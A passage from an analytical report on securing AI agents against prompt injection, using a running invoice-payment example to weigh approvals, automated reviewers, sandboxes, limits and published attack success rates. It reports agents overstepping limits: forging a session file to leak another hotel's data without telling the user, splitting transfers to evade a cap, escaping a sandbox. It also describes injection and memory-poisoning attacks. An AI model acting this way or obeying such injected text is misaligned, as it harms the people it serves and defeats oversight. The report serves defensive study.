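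In Yan's study, standing rules reduced the number of approval requests but weakened protection. One group set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The average number of requests fell from 18 to 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to decide on every action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked. Some participants may have liked the extras, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Alternatively, writing rules may have made people feel the matter was already under control, but the study did not test this.

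Approval requests can also give reviewers better information. OpenAI advises showing them the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. In an example from IMDA, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language and asks again if a command the user once permitted returns in a suspicious form. If the invoice agent's own model writes the explanation, a hidden passage in an invoice could make the model describe a thief's account as "the supplier's updated details". The company could instead use ordinary software to compare the account with the vendor records and display "new account, never paid before".

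IMDA also wants companies to check that reviewers are still examining the agent's actions carefully. It suggests tracking how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change the agent's actions, known as the override rate. Short response times or a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, since careful reviewers of a reliable agent would also reject very little. Response time has some experimental support. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though their confidence was nearly the same. A company could learn more by copying Anthropic's experiment and occasionally inserting a fake request that a reviewer should refuse.

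An agent's accuracy does not predict how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of results reliable, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

### Automated reviewers

The second decision can come from a model instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions before they run, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

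1. Tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits.
2. For other actions, a fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the reviewing model examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and may try a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

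The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might mislead it into a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an injection. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent if they look like an attack.

In Anthropic's tests, the second look reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting its history.

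The reviewer still did far better than people in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed, so on this task, adding a tired person to the automated check would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This difference may not be due to the mode, because users chose it themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, the reviewer at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, it missed 7%.

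Anthropic does not consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI goes further, saying that a reviewing model may recommend human review but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

The invoice agent shows why. Suppose a clerk tells it to process the morning's invoices, and it then tries to pay 940 euros to an account number from the fake attachment. A reviewer designed like Anthropic's would receive the clerk's instruction and the payment, but neither the attachment nor the vendor record. It could not determine where the account number came from, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledges and accepts to keep injections from reaching the reviewer. The payment itself fits the clerk's instruction. To catch it, the company would need a reviewer with access to the vendor records, or a flow policy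 that checks the number's origin.

### Sandboxes, limits and undo

Other controls make approval unnecessary by limiting the harm a wrong decision can do. A sandbox confines the effects of an agent's actions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh their benefits in most cases, but accept that careful development of such agents may be justified in a closed environment. When a coding agent works in a copy of the project, its mistakes stay in the copy, and the user needs to decide only once, when the work leaves it.

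Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The invoice agent could read and match invoices in a sandbox, then produce one list of proposed payments, but the payments have to happen outside it.

Spending and rate limits work there. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect, so the payment system should enforce the company's threshold. A limit written in the agent's prompt would depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Limits are also unaffected by fatigue. If the company's small invoices usually total about 15,000 euros a day, a daily cap of 20,000 would reduce the possible loss in the earlier example from 1.08 million euros to 20,000. However, an attacker who stays below the cap can steal more the next day, so someone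 still has to compare the payments with the invoices.

A reviewer has more time to catch a mistake if the company can undo the agent's action. The payment tool already accepts a date, so the company could hold every payment for two working days and send an employee the list each afternoon. An error would cost nothing if the employee found it in time. This still has the weaknesses of human review, but the employee can compare forty payments side by side, and six payments of 900 euros to one new account are easier to notice in a list than in six separate requests. For leaks, the company can only delay outgoing emails, because it cannot undo a disclosure.

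IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it or if no approval policy exists for it. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid review by acting when no reviewer is available.

### The invoice agent with better approvals

Suppose the company keeps all seven original tools and changes only which actions need approval. The payment and email systems could enforce the following rules.

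| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pay up to 1,000 euros to an account in the vendor records | No approval; 20,000 euros a day in total; held for two days |
| Pay more than 1,000 euros | An employee approves, after seeing the invoice and the order |
| Pay any amount to a new account | An employee first calls the supplier on the recorded number |
| Email a supplier's recorded address | No approval; one message per invoice |
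| Email anyone else | An employee approves, after reading the full text |
| Save a note about a supplier's bank details | Refused |

The fake invoice would now produce two requests, one to pay a new account and one to email an unknown auditor. The telephone call is the most valuable part of the design, because the real supplier would say that its account had not changed, whether or not the employee found the invoice suspicious.

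The number of requests also becomes manageable. If the company receives 200 invoices a day and 15 need a decision, an employee could spend ten minutes on each of those 15 and finish in two and a half hours. Approving every invoice would take almost seven hours.

The most the agent could pay out falls to 20,000 euros a day, which would go to suppliers the company knows and could usually be recovered. The agent could still email one supplier's prices to another, because emails to recorded addresses need no approval, and it could still disclose a bank balance in a web search. An employee could in theory approve every search, but would have to spot the one with a balance hidden in its wording among dozens of ordinary queries a day. Removing the search tool or the agent's access to bank balances is a better remedy for that leak than asking someone to review the searches.

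## Relying on the model to resist manipulation

Every limit described so far makes an agent less useful or takes up employees' time. Companies accept these drawbacks because a stranger can manipulate the model with text. If better training made such manipulation rare enough, a company could give its agent more tools, data and freedom.

### The laboratories' position

Anthropic has gone furthest towards relying on the model and the classifiers around it. According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference in July 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that, for prompt injection and data theft, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". A month later, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code and presented greater freedom as a main benefit, because capable models became "more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks".

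Other statements from the industry are more cautious. In a letter to the US government in March, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models" and recommended combining fixed controls with defences that reason. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". The laboratories argue that the failure rate is falling far enough to change what a company can safely allow its agents to do, but they don't promise a model that nobody can fool.

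### How developers train resistance

Part of the training teaches the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools has no authority. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, such as when a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and penalises it for sending the email. The model learns this ranking, but no software enforces it, which is why the style of a passage could influence a model more than its label, as Ye and colleagues found.

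Developers also train models on attacks. An automated attacker writes injections, the developer collects the ones that work, and further training teaches the model to ignore them. The attacker then looks for new ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that after OpenAI's own testers found a new class of injections, the company released a model trained on attacks to run the agent in its Atlas browser.

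An injection classifier is a separate check that estimates how likely a text is to contain hidden instructions. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the text, remove it or warn the model. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary emails. Anthropic's version, which it calls a probe, inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. In auto mode, another classifier checks the model's tool calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 argues that an attack therefore "would have to defeat both independently to succeed".

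If two checks each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would pass both. But an attack that looks like ordinary work may well pass both for the same reason.

### Attack success rates in late 2026

The Fable 5.1 system card, published in September, has unusually detailed results. The figures below describe an older model, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews.

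For coding and computer use (where the agent operates a screen as a person would), Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker. The security company Gray Swan developed Shade and trains it on the same scenarios that it later attacks. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks that people had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards in the table are injection probes, except in the browser test, which used all of auto mode.

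| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

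Both coding tests used the same model and the same 40 scenarios. The only difference was that Gray Swan had trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate was six times as high.

Anthropic traces the coding failures to another of its safety systems. A classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity work sent about 64% of requests in the stronger test to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the attacks most likely to succeed against it. A company that deploys the agent also has to count the attacks that succeed through the older model.

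Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, which it selected from its public competitions because they worked on several models. The table shows how likely an attacker is to find one that works within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

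The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. For Fable 5.1, the 15-attempt rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks using other tools. Shade's stronger version broke 38 of 40 coding scenarios, so an assessor who had seen only this benchmark would have wrongly considered coding nearly safe.

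Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run the test in which no attack on auto mode succeeded. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and withheld them from Anthropic. With no safeguards, the latest Claude models followed 0.09% of the injections on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.03% in Codex with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may be out of date. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

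### The trend since 2025

Models' resistance to manipulation has improved most clearly in computer use. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%), with 200 attempts per scenario.

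Browser agents improved too. In late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In September 2026, no browser attack got past auto mode on Fable 5.1, but that attacker had only ten attempts per scenario and had prepared its attacks on another model.

Models' resistance to manipulation in coding appears to have become worse. VentureBeat reported zero successful attacks in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, while Shade's original version succeeded 9.26% of the time against the newer Fable 5.1. The results differ partly because requests were diverted to Opus 4.8, and a different attacker may explain much of the rest.

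Attack success rates are difficult to compare across models because the tests change along with the models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 first had an attack success rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic reported results on an expanded version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Published rates have clearly fallen overall, but an assessor cannot treat them as a single trend and extrapolate it to zero.

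More capable models are not always harder to fool. Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, followed 19.47% of the stronger coding attacks, compared with 90.93% for Opus 5. Opus 5 sent many requests to Opus 4.8, but some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A real attacker can study a defence before attacking it, so fixed tests can mislead, as Narisetty and colleagues warned. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the researchers searched for successful attacks in four ways: using a model's internal calculations to choose better wording, training another model to write attacks, trying random changes, and having people devise attacks. They bypassed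 all 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Part of the work was a prize contest in which people attacked five defences.

The result applies only to those 12 defences, several of which protected models much weaker than today's, so later defences may not all fail as badly. But attacks have also succeeded in other studies. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* cites one group that bypassed all eight injection defences it tested, and another that evaded detectors that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it has left its task. The paper also notes that few researchers have tested defences for web agents in this way. In its own test design, the attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack after each response.

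Public red-teaming competitions, in which volunteers try to break systems with the developers' agreement, provide a larger pool of human attackers.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the earlier competition. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. The invoice agent faces this kind of attack when an emailed document tells it to make a payment. The researchers then selected a smaller set of the competition's attacks. With ten of them per goal, an attacker could break most models nearly 100% of the time, including two models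 that had not been in the competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes the later competition, which covered coding, computer use and other tool use in 41 scenarios. Participants had to manipulate the agent without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an open model, but failed against all the closed models.

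Opus 4.5 also appears in a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, where a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The model's published rates vary with the attacks tested: 0.5% in the competition, which counted all participants' attempts, including clumsy ones; 4.7% in the benchmark, which kept only strong attacks; and 8.0% in the browser test, which used an attacker that could adapt.

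Less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that he could get Claude Code with Opus 5 to run malicious code in auto mode (Willison, 2026). Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80%, but Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that these rates came from only five runs of each version. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

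Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker and only did ordinary work in an environment the attacker had prepared. Anthropic could fairly reply that its test of injections remains valid. But a company cares whether an outsider can run code on its computers, and here the classifier that was supposed to stop the attack classified each step as reasonable.

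### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
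| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant to manipulation, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That helps a lot when each attempt takes a day's work, but only a little when each one is just another automated email.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the measured rates show that they often aren't. If they were, Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate per attempt would give a 99% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts, but The Decoder reports 63%. In the browser test of Fable 5.1, a 2.64% rate over ten independent attempts would have broken about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but all 29 successful attacks fell in 10 of them. Some situations are easy to attack and others are very hard, so an average rate overstates the danger to a typical deployment and understates it for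 those that are easy to attack.

This clustering also makes a result of zero successes less certain. If all 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs were independent, zero successes would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten attempts at each scenario always turned out alike, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and a rate of up to 4% would still be plausible. Both calculations apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and Rehberger's attack was unlike them.

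Attackers who learn from failures raise their chances with every attempt. They can also send a text that works to every company with a similar agent, so one discovery may cause hundreds of failures at once. Detection can limit the number of attempts. If a classifier flags four in five injections and an employee investigates after five flagged emails, an attacker gets about six attempts. At 1% each, that is a 6% chance of success, instead of 63% with 100 attempts. The company has to count flagged emails across all senders, because an attacker can easily change addresses. Counting them does not help against a text that the classifier cannot recognise.

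### When a low rate is low enough

Whether an attack success rate is acceptable depends on how much damage each successful attack does. Suppose a research assistant works in a sandbox with no logins, and 100 attacks a year reach it. If 1% succeed and each one ruins a report that costs 200 euros to redo, the expected loss is 200 euros a year. A company would probably accept that in return for an assistant that can read any website.

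The original invoice agent could empty an account of 400,000 euros in one morning. With the same 100 attacks and the same 1% success rate, it has a 63% chance of being manipulated at least once, and the expected loss is about 250,000 euros. To reduce the expected loss to 200 euros, the success rate would have to fall to about one in 200,000. Showing that the rate is that low with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 independent attempts without a single success. Anthropic's coding tests included 8,000 attempts, 200 for each of 40 scenarios.

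### Whether a measured rate can replace a limit

Anthropic and Willison draw opposite conclusions from the auto mode results. Anthropic treats the measured failure rate as a reason to let Claude Code do more without asking. Willison wants to "double down" on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the failure rate is never zero.

Supporters of relaxing the limits can reply that limits fail too. The testers who served as the human check in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Sandboxes have flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, exploit one to read files outside its sandbox. A misconfigured rule may fail every time, and few companies measure how often that happens. Supporters also point out that Shade practises on the same scenarios it attacks and gets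 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may give them away.

Their opponents can answer that a measured injection rate describes one version of a model against one set of attacks. The rate for Fable 5.1 in coding rose from 9% to 57% with a better attacker, and no company can know which attacker it will face. Anyone can also buy access to the same model and practise in private, where nobody sees the failed attempts. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay a thief, however persuasive the email is. Removing the tool also prevents payments the model would make by mistake without any attack, which an injection rate does not measure.

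The opponents have the better argument about irreversible harm, because no published test comes close to establishing the rates a company would need. The model's resistance still matters, because every useful agent can do some harm within its limits, such as giving a clerk a misleading summary, and there the company depends on the model and on whoever reads its output. A company choosing between models whose 15-attempt rates are 1% and 40% should take the difference seriously even if it keeps every limit.

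### A more resistant invoice agent

A supporter of trained resistance would give the invoice agent a model like Fable 5.1, add an injection classifier and an action checker, and restore its general tools. The agent could then handle disputes, answer unusual questions and update a supplier's bank details without waiting for an employee. The best evidence for this design is the 0.0% attack success rate at 15 attempts for tool use on Gray Swan's benchmark. But the benchmark used fixed attacks, and a thief would have good reason to adapt theirs and could tell which ones worked by whether the money arrived.

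An opponent of relying on the model would keep all the narrower tools and data limits from the earlier designs, whichever model the company chose. The agent would be about as safe from theft as before, but employees would still handle every dispute, even if a newer model could deal with most of them safely.

The company can do better by weighing each limit separately. Hiding the text of emails from the model prevents it from doing some of its most useful work. With a resistant model, the company could reasonably let the agent read disputes and write its own replies, if the agent can open only one supplier's record and write only to that supplier's recorded address. The worst likely result is then a foolish email to a known supplier. Requiring account numbers to come from the vendor records is much less restrictive, since it delays only the few invoices on which a supplier really has changed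 banks. An employee can settle each of those with a phone call, while a single failure without the rule could empty the account.

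## Does risk rise with each dimension or only when they combine?

To weigh its limits one by one, the company would need to know how much risk each removes, and the approaches described so far imply different answers. Rating methods assume that each step up a scale adds risk. For example, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) pairs five levels of autonomy with risks that rise from "minimal" to "very high". The Rule of Two implies that risk jumps when an agent combines certain abilities, while flow control implies that this happens only if data can also pass between them.

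The table applies these views to one danger, the theft of the supplier list from an invoice agent that reads strangers' email.

| What else the agent can do | Risk according to ratings | Rule of Two | Flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | None | None |
| Open supplier records | Higher | None | None |
| Send email | Higher | None | None |
| Both | Highest | High | High |
| Both, but software keeps records out of emails | Highest | High, unless the software counts as a reliable check | None |

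Part of this question can be answered without an experiment, because the theft requires both abilities. Even in the 182-task test of *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, the central security result follows from logic, since a model cannot call a hidden tool. Experiments are needed to learn what happens when an agent that already has all the necessary abilities gets more tools, memory or freedom.

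### What a fair test needs

A fair test keeps the model, the task and the attack the same and changes one dimension. To learn whether two dimensions combine, researchers need four versions of the agent: one with neither feature, one with each feature alone, and one with both. If $r$ is the share of attacks that succeed, the interaction between features $A$ and $B$ is

$$I = r_{AB} - r_A - r_B + r_0$$

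Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time with neither feature, 5% with $A$, 6% with $B$ and 40% with both. Then $I$ is 40 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 31 percentage points, which fits the conjunction view. If each feature simply added its own risk, $I$ would be zero.

A test of whether two design choices interact has to be large. At success rates around 20%, reliably detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points takes about 500 independent attempts per version. *SecureClaw* (2026) has the right design, removing two data controls separately and together, but it ran only 24 attacks per version. It counted leaks through one channel and found none with both controls in place, none without the first, five without the second and six without either. The second control accounted for nearly all the protection, and one extra leak is too little evidence to show whether the two interact.

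Keeping the attack the same is hard because an attacker would adapt to each version of the agent. In *SEAL* (2026), researchers tuned a poisoned tool description against an agent with three tools. The same text failed completely when the agent had 20 tools. After they tuned it on larger sets of tools, it worked about two-thirds of the time. A tester who reused the first text could have wrongly concluded that adding 17 tools made the agent safe.

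The test also has to record what the agent did. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines four cases in which an agent made an unauthorised transfer. In three, the agent sent text identical to a protected note. In the fourth, it had only looked up the weather and sent a message, so it sent no protected data. Counting all four as data theft would overstate the harm.

### More tools and wider permissions

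In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B with and without tools. They gave the models requests to transfer money under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting payments to evade the cap. The 1,500 runs involved no attacker. Without tools, Llama never recommended breaking the rule. With a transfer tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was worded. In one example, it refused to send $2,000 when it could only reply in text, but sent $1,000 twice when it had the tool.

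The comparison is imperfect because a model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer. A fair test compares what the model recommended with what it did. By that test, the result for Llama is striking, but Mistral sometimes gave rule-breaking advice even without tools, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance. Both models are also old and fairly weak.

Beyond the first tool, the number of tools is a poor predictor of risk. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) tests an attack that reconstructs the data behind an agent's tools. Adding irrelevant tools, up to a total of 20, barely affected the attack. Adding relevant tools usually weakened it, because the model became less likely to choose the one the attacker wanted.

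Who supplies the tools may matter more. In *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), attacks that spread from one tool server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time through MCP and 19.7% through other integrations. But switching to MCP changes how an agent discovers, describes and isolates its tools all at once, so the result cannot show which change accounts for the difference.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) isolates one argument of one tool: the hotel whose data the agent fetches. A user authorized to see several hotels' data is working on one of them and asks the agent for another's figures under a plausible business pretext. In one version of the tool, the model specifies the hotel in the tool call. In another, the server takes the hotel from the session. In a third, the model still specifies the hotel but is instructed never to fetch another hotel's data.

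| Model | Model names the hotel | Session sets the hotel | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 leaked | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The 12 leaks in the middle column bypassed the tool. The agents used a shell to replace or edit the file that recorded which hotel the session covered, and none told the user. The safer tool therefore failed only when combined with a shell, an unprotected file and a model that would tamper with it.

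The researchers first concluded that the shell was the cause, then tested this on Claude Opus 5, which leaked nothing in 15 trials with a shell and 15 without. A shell is necessary for this kind of forgery, but a rating that adds a fixed amount of risk for having one would be wrong for Claude and far too low for Gemini. With only 15 trials, however, Claude's true rate could be as high as 20%. The researchers propose signing the session record so that no agent can forge it, whatever its model.

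Results from restricting permissions favour the flow view. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) compares five policy configurations, each with 36 attack runs and 24 ordinary ones. One configuration prevented all harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. Another let all the ordinary tasks succeed but allowed harm in two attack runs. In both, the agent leaked a secret by placing it in a request that the policy authorised it to send. The configurations combine several controls, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one dimension.

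Nobody appears to have tested the Rule of Two directly by taking an agent with all three properties and removing each in turn. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a survey of 1,360 MCP servers, supports the rule indirectly. It found that 27.2% of the servers had tools that could play a part in an attack, but most servers offered only a single capability, so an attacker would have to chain several together. The survey counts opportunities for such chains but doesn't measure how often attackers succeed.

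### Adding memory

Memory can raise or lower risk depending on what is in it. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) studies an agent that writes reusable procedures, called skills, from experience. Some of these skills involved carrying out requests found in posts without checking that the user had authorised them. The agent added an outside account to a confidential leadership channel in six of six runs with a library containing such skills, and in none of six with an empty library. Only the library changed, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons available, though it covers a single scenario.

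In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), correct, relevant records already in memory made attacks harder. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 60% of the time when its memory started empty. When it started with such records, only 25% of attempts even planted the false record. But retrieving ten past records for each task instead of three made attacks more successful. A scale that records only whether memory persists would miss the effects of both its contents and the number of records retrieved.

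*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two real agents. One type of poisoning succeeded 64.5% of the time against Hermes and 8.3% against OpenClaw. Hermes saves facts freely and loads them into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. This difference in memory design is a plausible cause of the gap, but the two products also differ in many other ways.

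### One agent or several

The most thorough controlled comparison concerns how many agents share a task. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 13 arrangements of agents. The table shows how often, in percent, agents based on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
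|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator directing four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Four specialists working in a fixed order | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists communicating freely | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

Splitting the work usually raised the rate, probably because a specialist told only to click a button could not see what the click was for. Specialists that communicated freely could see the whole browser task and refused it more often. But no arrangement was safest everywhere, and splitting the work also split the tools among the agents, so either change could have affected the rate. The attacker was the agent's own user, so the rates may not carry over to an injection in a supplier's email.

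Hagag and colleagues also varied memory, so its interaction with how the agents were organized can be calculated. In the coding tasks, letting agents see one another's full history raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8% under a coordinator, but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% when the specialists communicated freely. The effects differ by about 12 percentage points. With 160 tasks per version, that difference is only just outside what chance could easily produce, but it suggests that the risk of shared memory depends on how the agents are organized.

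The choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks under any arrangement. *ORBIT* (2026) uses the same browser benchmark and found that moving Qwen from a single agent to a coordinated team raised its completion rate from 17% to 36%. The rates for four models working alone ranged from 0% to 27%. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) also found no consistent ranking of single agents and teams, and it found large differences between software frameworks with the same basic structure.

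### Supervised and unsupervised runs

Autonomy is the least tested of the four dimensions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* classified 221 papers by autonomy. Of these, 148 study fully autonomous systems and only 34 study systems that need approval at critical points.

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) comes close to a fair test, with 960 trials in which the assistant had to request approval and 960 in which it did not. The assistant checked whether a software package was trustworthy in three of the trials that required approval and six of those that did not. Having to ask did not make the models more careful in this experiment. But because a script automatically granted all 4,498 approval requests, the results don't show whether a person would have stopped a bad installation.

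*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) suggests that autonomy affects the size of a failure more than its type. It sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both autonomy levels in the paper. The two levels differed in the form each failure took, how far it reached and whether anyone could undo it.

These experiments contradict the idea that every step up a dimension makes attacks more likely to succeed. The idea is easier to defend as a claim about potential harm, because another tool or permission never reduces the worst an agent could do. The conjunction view explains why a missing ability prevents a whole class of attack, but not why agents with all three abilities differ so much. Flow control explains more of these differences, such as the secret in an authorised request, but it explains little about why Gemini forged its session file and Claude did not.

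### Unsafe action rate and escalation distance

Comparisons would be easier if researchers used the same measures, and Dehghantanha proposed several in a March 2026 survey. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks its policy. The policy adherence rate is the share of its executed actions that comply. Suppose the invoice agent carries out 400 actions across 50 scenarios, and eight of those actions, spread over six scenarios, break policy. Its unsafe action rate is 6/50, or 12%, while its policy adherence rate is 392/400, or 98%. The adherence rate looks reassuring only because most of the actions are routine lookups.

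Privilege escalation distance requires no attacks. An assessor draws a graph of the agent's stages, much as in toxic-flow analysis, and counts the steps from untrusted inputs $U$ to privileged actions $\Pi$:

$$\text{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \text{dist}(u, \pi)$$

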